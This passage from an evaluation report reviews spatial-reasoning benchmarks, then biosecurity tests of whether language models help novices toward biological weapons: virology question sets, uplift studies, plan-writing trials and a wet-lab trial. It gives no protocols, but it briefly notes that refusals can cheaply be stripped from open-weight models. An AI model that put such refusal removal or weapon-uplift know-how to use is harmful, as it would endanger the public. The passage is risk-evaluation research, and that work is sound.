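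*SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su et al., 2026) tests whether models can predict the result of a change they are not shown. In its motivating example, a robot has to take an envelope from under a book with a cup on top, and must predict that sliding the book will move the cup too. People answered 87.2% of the questions correctly, and the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered 58.0%. Six models specially trained on spatial tasks scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, compared with 25.9% for guessing.

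Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 69.4% on questions where the whole room rotated, but only 45.3% on those where one object moved, turned or disappeared. Li, Su and colleagues suggest that a general grasp of the layout is enough to answer questions about a rotated room, while questions about a single object also require the model to work out which other things move and which stay put.

Neither benchmark included GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the newest Claude models, so the gaps they report may no longer exist in models of that size. Tests that included newer models found rapid progress. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested relations that survive bending and stretching, such as whether a path is unbroken, an animal is inside a fence or a rope is knotted. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 24.3% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra 59.5%. In *SpaceAct* (2026), a set of interactive 3D tasks, Claude Opus 5.5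 solved 93.2%, GPT-6 Astra 84.1% and Gemini 4 Argon 65.9%, while seven other models averaged 25.6%. On the 534 tasks in *SofaSpace* (2026), which include planning movements and judging whether they are valid or feasible, OpenAI's Astra scored 90.6%, Claude scored 47.2% and every other model scored below 15%.

| Source | Date | What the model had to do | Best model tested | Score | For comparison |
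|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | 2025 | Change viewpoint, from pictures | GPT-4V | 28.0% | People 80.0%, chance 25.0% |
| Gao and colleagues | June 2026 | Complete tasks in simulated places | GPT-5 | 17.4% | Best open model 14.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | July 2026 | Answer 14 kinds of question about pictures | GPT-5.4 | 61.0 | People 87.8 |
| Ge and colleagues | September 2026 | Answer questions about paths, enclosures and knots | GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | Chance 7.9% |
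| Li, Su and colleagues | October 2026 | Predict the result of an unseen change | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% | People 87.2%, chance 25.9% |
| *SpaceAct* | October 2026 | Solve interactive 3D tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.2% | Seven weaker models 25.6% |
| *SofaSpace* | November 2026 | Plan and judge movements | Astra | 90.6% | Claude 47.2% |

The rows measure different things, so the difference between 17.4% and 93.2% doesn't measure progress. The MindTopo scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are a better guide because both models took the same test.

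High averages can hide narrow weaknesses. In *SofaSpace*, Astra succeeded on 92.8% of planning tasks but got only 26.3% of the judgements about feasibility right, and Claude got none right. With only 19 such judgements, the exact figures are unreliable, but a gap of more than 60 points within one test deserves a follow-up. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) found that Astra correctly answered 95.0% of one set of left-or-right questions, but only 56.7% of questions about which way an object was facing. On the runs that both models completed, Claude Fable got 72.2% of the facing questions right and Astra got 50.0%. In *SpaceAct*, none of the nine models that finished the hardest maze test solved it.

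Answering questions about a spatial relation is also easier for models than acting on it. In MindTopo, GPT-6 Astra answered 62.0% of the questions about knots correctly but won only 20.7% of the games in which it had to untangle ropes by moving their ends until no two crossed. All 13 models scored higher on questions than on planning. On the easier half of the benchmark, for which Ge and colleagues had human scores, the strongest model scored below people on both questions and planning.

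*ManipScope* (2026) tested models as controllers for robot arms. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 185 of 240 attempts and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 58. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra in some scenes and worse in others. It moved a cup onto a pad in one of five attempts, while GPT-6 Astra did so in four. Neither version lifted a pot onto a pad, which Claude Opus 5.5 did in two of five attempts. Five attempts per scene are too few to rank the two versions, but the results are a reason to test each new version instead of assuming that it kept its predecessor's skills.

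Some older tests no longer separate the best models. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 100% on a visual correspondence task in *Space-X* (2026), and Argon reached 94.4% on a spatial relations task. Combining information from several views was harder. GPT-6 Astra scored 70.7% alone and 87.1% inside a system that gathered clues from the pictures step by step. A new model's perfect score on the saturated tasks doesn't show whether it can do harder spatial work.

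Standard benchmarks can also make models look more alike than they are. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains 235 problems that students thought were easy for people but that leading chatbots had failed around October 2025. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on the text problems (84.0% and 83.3%), but Gemini did better on problems with images (66.9%, compared with 58.7% for GPT-5.5). Open-weight models tended to do worse on these problems than closed models with similar scores on a widely used general index. No model scored above 57.1% on counting objects in pictures.

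Letting models run code did not always help. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained nine points on the text problems, but GPT-5.4 lost five. Santelmo and colleagues looked at such failures and found that models often wrote correct code but copied the input into it wrongly.

Because the students chose problems that models had already failed, the collection is useful for finding weaknesses but can't show how common they are. It also has no human baseline, so it only assumes that the problems are easy for people.

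### Predicting a chain reaction from a still picture

The leaning stack of boxes described earlier fell because its centre of mass was 2.5 centimetres too far to the right. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tests models on situations like this, where a small difference in one measurement decides the outcome. Each picture shows a contraption in which a ball sets off three to five mechanisms, such as pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes, joined by ramps. The model has to say which of the people in the picture will be hit and killed, and a physics simulator provides the correct answer.

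The pictures come in pairs. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket at one end of a seesaw with spikes under it. If the counterweight at the other end is 1.25 squares wide, the seesaw tips and the spikes hit the person below, but nothing happens if it is 1.50 squares wide. Only that person's outcome differs between the two pictures. A model that gives the same answer for both is right about that person in only one of them, so it never gets the whole pair right.

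On the full set of 427 pairs, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were right about the deciding person in 75% of pictures, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 61%. The two GPT models got both pictures completely right in about 40% of pairs, and Opus 5.5 did so in 16%. Ferrara tested other recent models on a smaller set of 62 pairs, where Gemini 4 Argon was right about the deciding person in 71% of pictures and Claude Fable 5.2 in 69%.

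To find out where the models went wrong, Ferrara tested them again with increasingly specific hints. The table shows accuracy on the deciding person for the smaller set.

| Help given | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 58% | 57% |
| A pointer to the step that decides the outcome | 65% | 73% | 59% |
| The calculation for that step, with the quantities it needs | 91% | 86% | 82% |

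Replacing the picture with exact coordinates changed the unaided scores by at most six points. Misreading the picture was therefore not the main problem for these three models, although it was for GPT-4o on the picture version of the viewpoint task. Knowing which step mattered was not enough for Opus and Haiku, but all three models did well once they had the calculation.

Ferrara concludes that the models fail to find and compute the deciding quantity on their own. The evidence mostly supports this, but the last hint includes quantities that a still picture can't show, such as the ball's speed when it reaches a ledge. Without the hint, a model has to estimate these from the rules and the drawing, and Ferrara did not measure how well the models do so. The hint also helped the two GPT-6 models much less, raising their scores from 75% to about 80% on the full set.

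DominoBench has no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether people would do better than the models. Ferrara ran the models with their tools disabled or restricted. A model that could write and run its own simulation might do considerably better, which matters if the system under evaluation will have such tools.

The models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Without hints, the four Claude models that completed the full set put the deciding person's chance of death at either at least 80% or at most 20% in most pictures. Those confident predictions were right only 59% to 63% of the time. A user who asked one of these models whether a stack of boxes was safe could get a definite answer that was little better than chance.

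### Impossible events in video

Tests with video often borrow a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that seem to break the rules. A benchmark shows a possible event and a nearly identical impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. A model that predicts upcoming frames should make a larger error on the impossible video. If *E* is that error, the model passes when

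E(impossible) > E(possible)

According to *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, IntPhys 2 uses videos to test four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along unbroken paths and do not pass through each other. In a related benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs, the model answers the same question about two similar videos with opposite correct answers and gets credit only if it answers both correctly. This makes it hard to succeed by recognising a familiar scene.

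Averaging the prediction error over the whole video can mislead testers. A flickering shadow in one corner might raise the error more than a vanishing ball. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) therefore marks where and when the evidence of the impossible event is visible, and measures the error only there.

Models that generate video need a different check, because a video can end correctly after an impossible sequence of events. Ge and colleagues had seven video generators produce solutions to MindTopo's planning puzzles. Some of the 1,890 videos ended with the puzzle solved, but none passed every check on the steps in between. For a safety evaluator, a convincing last frame is therefore no evidence that the model has represented a workable procedure.

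### Whether training on images and video closes the gap

Comparing a text-only model with a multimodal one rarely settles this question, because the two usually also differ in size, training text and training method. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed these differences by training models in matched pairs. Both models in a pair received the same text in the same order, including captions and the text of illustrated web pages. One model also received the pictures, while the other received blank filler of the same length in their place. The researchers trained pairs at six model sizes and tested every model on text-only spatial problems.

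At the largest size, the model trained with pictures scored 44.3% and its blank-filler twin scored 39.9%. Pictures therefore helped with problems stated only in words, but larger size and the computing power that came with it helped far more. The blank-filler models improved from 15.1% at the smallest size to 39.9% at the largest without any pictures. The benefit of pictures did not grow steadily with size. It was about 1.2 percentage points at two of the middle sizes, and there was no benefit at another size.

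The gains also depended on the task. Averaged over the largest model's training, pictures added 5.2 points on planning, 3.0 on navigation and 2.9 on locating objects. These tasks require a model to track an arrangement as it changes. For spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense, the average difference was close to zero. That fits Singh, He and Linzen's earlier finding that image training did not help models count shapes from a drawing program.

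Wu and colleagues' largest model uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, and a second training run might not produce the same result. Their experiment is still the cleanest evidence here that ordinary image training fills part of the spatial gap in text, though only a fairly small part.

Training directly on spatial tasks can help more, at least on similar tasks. Li, Su and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on questions generated by the same process as their benchmark. Its score on the benchmark rose from 34.0% to 65.7%, and its average scores on six other benchmarks also improved. But the six spatial specialist models they tested scored close to chance, even though they had also received spatial training. The description "trained on spatial data" is therefore too vague for evaluators to rely on.

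Ge and colleagues got more mixed results when they trained a smaller Qwen model on their puzzles. The model improved much more at answering questions than at planning, and training on some tasks carried over unevenly to others.

Another approach is to have a model draw the new situation before it answers. The model that Bigverdi et al. trained generates a rough view of the room from the spot marked X, and in their examples these views keep the overall layout even where details are wrong. Li, Su and colleagues found that pictures and videos of the predicted outcome helped less reliably than explicit information about objects' 3D positions. A generated picture can help only if the model has already worked out roughly where things will be.

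There is less evidence about video training. None of these experiments compares matched models trained with and without video, as Wu and colleagues did for still images, so it is unclear how much training on videos of falling objects improves a model's written advice about such objects.

Even where pictures helped, the models made elementary physical mistakes. Wu and colleagues asked them for step-by-step instructions to rearrange piles of blocks. The largest model trained with pictures solved 27.6% of these problems, compared with 21.0% for its counterpart trained without them. The picture-trained model's plans stopped short of the goal less often, but they more often included a step that was impossible at that point, such as picking up a block with another on top.

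## Testing laboratory know-how with written questions

Software can check every step in a plan for moving blocks, but laboratory plans are harder to check because an experiment's success often depends on know-how that experienced staff have never written down. Evaluators have tried to turn some of that know-how into written questions, especially in biology.

### Why tacit knowledge matters so much in biology

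A model can do much of the work of attacking a computer network itself by writing and running code. Making a biological weapon also takes physical work, which a text-trained model needs a person to do. Evaluators worry that a model could give an untrained person enough help to succeed. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, note that people often cite tacit knowledge, the know-how missing from published papers, as a reassuring obstacle to such an attempt. Models weaken that obstacle if most of the missing know-how can be conveyed in text. Otherwise, even a model trained on every published paper could be of little use to a beginner.

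Developers already make decisions that depend on this. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain such weapons. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the evidence eight developers use for such decisions. Closed questions that a computer can mark made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. None of the evaluations included laboratory work, which Ho and Berg attribute to cost.

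### Making questions hard to look up

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models. Its questions describe virology experiments that have run into problems, often with an image, and ask for an explanation. According to Ho and Berg, the question writers aimed for problems that matter in practice, have no answer on the internet and often depend on tacit knowledge.

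A harmless example shows the format. A cyclist has fitted a new chain, and it skips when she pedals hard, although the gears are correctly adjusted. The test offers four statements:

- The sprockets have probably worn to fit the old chain.
- Tightening the gear cable will cure the skipping.
- The old chain would probably have skipped less.
- Fitting another new chain will cure the skipping.

The first and third are true, and a model scores only if it selects both of them and nothing else. Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, writes out the rule in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If *S*ᵢ is the set of true statements in question *i*, Ŝᵢ is the set the model selects, and there are *N* questions, then

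accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

The bracketed term is 1 when the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise. VCT questions have four to ten statements. Someone who flipped a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question about 0.1%.

This rule explains much of why experts' scores look so poor. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. If a person judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, and the judgements are independent, they will get all *n* right with probability *q*ⁿ. With seven statements, a score of 22.1% corresponds to judging about 81% of statements correctly, and a score of 61% to about 93%. These figures are rough because the real judgements are unlikely to be independent, but they show that a nearly threefold difference in score can come from a much smaller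 difference in knowledge.

There is also direct evidence that ordinary searching doesn't help much with the VCT. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices who could use the internet but no language models scored 5.1% on it. LAB-Bench, a broad set of multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse, is less well protected against searching, since a few of the novices found some of its questions posted in full online.

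Ho and Berg raise a different objection to LAB-Bench. In its ProtocolQA section, the model has to find an error inserted into published laboratory instructions. It is unclear how closely these artificial errors resemble the ones people make, and anyone actually following the instructions could read the correct version. The VCT is based on problems that occur in laboratory work, so it is the better test of know-how.

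OpenAI took a similar approach in an unpublished set of questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which it built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The tacit-knowledge questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, and the troubleshooting questions to anyone who has not tried the procedure. OpenAI used two human baselines, the experts' consensus score of 80% and the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%. A model that scored 70% would beat most experts working alone but fall short of their consensus, so reporting only one baseline could make that score look alarming or reassuring.

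OpenAI still listed this set among its tests for GPT-5.5 Instant. The contents of the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) no longer include it under that name, but they do include an open-ended ProtocolQA and two other troubleshooting tests.

Question writers can also use unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 private results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026. The model cannot have read them, but 21 results are enough to detect only large differences between models.

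Published results have another weakness as test material, because authors choose their clearest images. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that questions built on such images may miss the ambiguity of everyday work, where experiments fail and observations conflict. Its BioBasicsBench instead gives agents raw data from 100 routine tasks. This addresses the shortage of written records of failure, one of the gaps expected from reporting bias.

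### Current scores

Zhang and colleagues recall that when the VCT came out in 2025, the leading model already outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own areas. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship scored about 61%, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to that.

GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a revision that SecureBio designed to be harder to solve with shortcuts. If shortcuts had produced much of the original score, the model should have scored lower on the revised test.

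The table adds three related SecureBio tests, which cover work with human pathogens, general molecular biology and highly specialised biology. SecureBio measured the results in the first row. Reflection measured the rest and tested only open-weight models.

| Test | How the model answers | Human experts | Strong model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, all questions | Selects every true statement | 21.6% | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 61% |
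| VCT-v2, questions without images | Selects every true statement | 21.1% | GLM-5.2 | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Selects every true statement | 31% | Beam | 61.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Selects every true statement | 33% | Kimi K3 | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | Writes an answer | 14% | Kimi K3 | 47.9% |

Models that anyone can download therefore score far above the expert baselines too, even if the developer's own service would refuse the questions. The human scores are only a rough comparison. On the two capabilities tests, which cover human pathogens and molecular biology, experts answered only questions that matched their expertise, while the models answered all of them.

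Scores also depend on how refusals are treated. SecureBio left refused questions out of GPT-6.2 Astra's score, which is right for estimating what the model knows. On the three tests that involve selecting statements, Reflection counted every answer that didn't match as wrong, so a refusal would look like ignorance. Differences like these are why GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes developers' biological evaluations as hard to compare.

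Newer models don't improve on every test. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than its predecessors on the pathogen test but worse on the molecular biology and World-Class Biology tests. Its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

### Giving advice and writing instructions

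The troubleshooting questions in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, require the model to write its own advice. This is closer to the situation of a beginner with a failed experiment, who has no list of statements to choose from. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry questions. A model first outscored them in mid-2024. By late 2025 every leading model the Institute tested had done so, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts in relative terms, which would be a little over 80% on the biology questions.

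The Institute also wrote questions based on photographs, worded as a novice might ask them when an instruction is unclear or an instrument gives a strange reading. These questions test whether a model can use a picture when a beginner would not know how to describe what it shows. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks. Models scored far below the experts until mid-2025, when some beat them for the first time.

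Both results rely on language models to grade the troubleshooting answers, and the Institute says it is still working on checking such graders. The photographs also give the model more information than a real beginner might, because someone chose what to photograph and knew it was worth asking about. A novice can ruin an experiment without noticing anything odd.

In another group of tests, models write complete laboratory instructions, or protocols. Two grading models score each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential part is missing. To check the scoring, the Institute had people try a selection of the protocols in a laboratory. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

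People without scientific training also wrote better protocols with a model's help. Their odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times those of a group using only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Multiplying the odds by 4.7 multiplies the success rate by a smaller factor, which depends on the starting rate. With the same odds ratio, the success rate with a model would be about 20% if 5% of the internet group had succeeded, and about 88% if 60% had. An evaluator therefore can't work out from the ratio alone how many people could write a workable protocol.

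The comparison also doesn't measure how many participants could carry out such instructions. They wrote instructions, and they succeeded if the document contained the necessary information. The Institute has studied hands-on work separately.

### Novices working with several models

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons on written and computer-based tasks. They used eight sets of biology problems and gave participants up to 13 hours on the longest. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

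The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. After adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so novices with models were right roughly three and a half times as often.

On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts who could not use models scored 22.2%. On the pathogen test, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts outscored the assisted novices on the molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%.

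The study had 57 participants, but only ten of them, all from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions. Each answered many questions, alternating between working with and without models. This cancels out differences in ability between people, but ten people are still a narrow basis for a claim about novices in general. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and mostly did one programming or design task each.

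Models often did better alone than with a novice. The best model scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice the assisted novices' score, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42.2% for assisted novices. On the pathogen test, the average score for models alone (41.1%) was almost the same as the assisted novices' score. The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, some participants found those questions posted online, which could have given them help that the models did not have.

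The novices may have lost points by trusting the models too little. About 83% tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring helps on a test where the models are more accurate than the user, but outside the test a novice can't easily tell when it will help. Even when participants were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

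The gap means that a model's own score can overstate how much the model would help a beginner. The gap could also close quickly if people learn to use models better, so an uplift result depends on the users tested as well as the model.

On one long design task, access to models made no clear difference. Novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Everyone had received the key published paper, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that finding it would have been the hardest part. But the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section, and some models refused to help, so the result is only suggestive evidence that part of the models' benefit elsewhere came from finding published information.

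Zhang and colleagues argue that models may be lowering the barrier posed by expertise and tacit technical knowledge. Their results support this for knowledge people can use at a desk. Nobody in the study handled any material, and the researchers leave open how the results carry over to a laboratory.

### Trials in which people write a plan

Some developers ask novices for a whole plan instead of answers to separate questions. Anthropic ran such a trial for Claude Opus 4, in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift and that the result contributed to the stricter protections. Zhang and colleagues also criticise earlier trials of this kind for having as few as eight to ten participants.

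Ho and Berg could not work out what Anthropic's score meant. The group with only the internet scored 25%, and one threshold for serious concern was a fivefold improvement, which would require a score of 125%. Anthropic had not published the marking scheme or the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg accept that some details of these tests could be dangerous to publish, but doubt that the range of possible scores is one of them.

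Reflection's trial for Beam, its first open-weight model, is more fully documented. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory project, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Specialists wrote a marking scheme with 14 weighted elements, which accounted for 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far through the project's stages the plan would have worked. The specialists deliberately left out several important elements so that the scheme could not serve as a guide.

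The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1. Eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 and nine of the ten using Beam scored zero.

Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no group working without a model. It compared only Beam with Kimi K3 and found no statistically significant difference. A test on which almost everyone scores zero is also poor at detecting small improvements, such as a plan that gets further but still misses every element on the list.

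Beam scored 61% on the written pathogen test, about twice the expert figure, yet nine of the ten novices who used it produced plans that scored zero. The novices may not have known what to ask, or Beam may have refused some of their requests. It refused 64.6% of a separate set of high-risk biological prompts. If refusals explain the zeros, the trial could give false reassurance, because the UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusals from open-weight models.

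Reflection states that the trial "does not capture tacit knowledge, laboratory skill", access to equipment, or whether a plan would work in practice.

### Which kinds of tacit knowledge a written question can reach

Of Collins's three kinds, relational tacit knowledge suits written questions best, because people could put it into words but haven't. In the cyclist's problem, for example, an experienced mechanic knows that a new chain can skip on worn sprockets, but a beginner may never have heard this. Once a question writer has put that knowledge into four statements, a model's answer can show that it has the knowledge. The VCT probably tests mostly this kind.

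Written questions can test only part of collective knowledge. Test writers can ask whether a result is good enough to act on, and use an answer key that records what several specialists agreed. A model may well learn such judgements from how specialists write. But the key records one group's opinion at one date, so it can't test whether the model would notice that the group had changed its mind or that another laboratory does things differently.

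Written questions mostly cannot test somatic knowledge. They can cover what an overtightened bolt looks like, or why a mechanic stops turning when she does, but even a perfect answer would not show that whoever gave it could tighten the bolt correctly.

Ho and Berg make the same criticism of developers' tests. Multiple-choice questions and text-based plan-writing trials generally don't test somatic knowledge, so someone who thinks hands-on skill is the main obstacle could dismiss all of these results. But they argue that this view may overstate the obstacle. Experts discussing the risks from synthetic virology treat somatic skill as important, but not as clearly more important than other difficulties. Much tacit knowledge is also not somatic, so high scores on written tests should still change the mind of anyone who had counted on tacit knowledge in general as a barrier.

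Jia and colleagues rank laboratory skills by how long a novice would need to learn them. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without, while diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years. On that account, written tests miss the bodily skills, which are the easy ones, but questions like the VCT's are meant to measure the judgement that takes longest to acquire. Written tests would therefore be more informative about danger than the somatic objection implies.

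Their evidence for the short learning times is indirect. They cite the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter a yearly competition in engineering biology. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work with teachers, equipment and a reason to persist, but not how long it takes someone working alone from a chatbot's instructions, or how often such a person would give up.

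Failures in the laboratory aren't conclusive either. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that models often gave novices wrong advice in a 2025 laboratory trial by the research group Active Site, so poor manual skill was not the only thing holding the participants back.

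## Testing know-how in a real laboratory

The largest public trial of whether language models help novices in a laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with language models did not complete the main sequence of tasks more often than novices with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, had found that models made novices far more accurate on written and computer-based biology problems.

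Some readers thought the laboratory result confirmed that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier to misuse. Others thought the models of 2025 were not good enough to help. These explanations lead to very different expectations about later models, so the details of the trial matter.

### How the Active Site trial worked

Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so "novice" means someone new to laboratory work but not necessarily to biology. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

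People in the first group could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 at the start, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 after their release in August. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so refusals are less likely to explain the result than in Reflection's plan-writing trial. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment. Neither group could ask another person for technical help. The study's computers blocked email and messaging, and participants could read online forums but not post on them.

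The five tasks were to measure out tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus, and measure an amount of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the "core sequence", which stands in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

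The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Two couriers, who had no part in the judging, collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups together. The researchers registered the trial's main measure before it began, and their full analysis plan before learning who was in which group. After the trial, they lowered the pass mark for virus production because they had supplied too little material for the original mark to be realistic. They made that change before unblinding, so they could not have chosen it to favour one group.

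The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, was one of the funders. It had a representative on the advisory board and advised on the design, but had no authority over it.

### Results for each task

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of each group that succeeded at each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
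| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These results show no uplift.

The clearest sign that models helped was in cell culture, where 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was a little wider, at 79.7% to 62.5% (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for the greater chance that at least one would show a gap by luck, so neither P value is strong evidence on its own. People with models also succeeded at cell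 culture about six days earlier and in fewer attempts.

Because pass or fail is a crude measure when most people fail, Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of cloning. Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception. Both counts look more impressive than they are because the steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four.

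A statistical analysis that accounted for this order estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. Getting further without finishing still matters to a safety evaluator, because someone with more than eight weeks might complete a task they had only begun in the trial.

### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core sequence. The risk ratio compares the two groups by dividing one success rate by the other:

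risk ratio = (4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean that models made no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If two more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, and the headline result would have been a higher success rate with models than without.

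A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than their pilot work suggested, and the internet group's success rate was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a near-doubling to about 12% (an odds ratio of 2), and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17% (an odds ratio of 3).

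The result does rule out a high success rate with models. With 4 successes among 77 people, a standard 95% interval is about 2% to 13%. The models of mid-2025, used as these people used them, did not enable even a fifth of novices to complete the sequence in eight weeks.

The researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that access to AI models helps to a similar but not identical degree on each task, so the better-measured tasks inform the estimates for the others. They also allowed for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that, for a typical task of this kind, access multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this interval and an 85.5% probability that access gave some benefit.

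That estimate is more informative than the headline comparison, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, because so few people had completed the tasks. It also describes a single typical task, and its ability to detect a difference probably comes largely from cell culture, where success rates were far from zero. The equivalent estimate for the three core tasks was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Evaluators need to know both that the trial found no significant difference and that it estimated a 1.4-fold increase.

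### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the predictions for the core sequence with what happened. The table also includes the rates that Hong and colleagues had planned for. Its last column shows the rate with models divided by the rate without them.

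| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Rates assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

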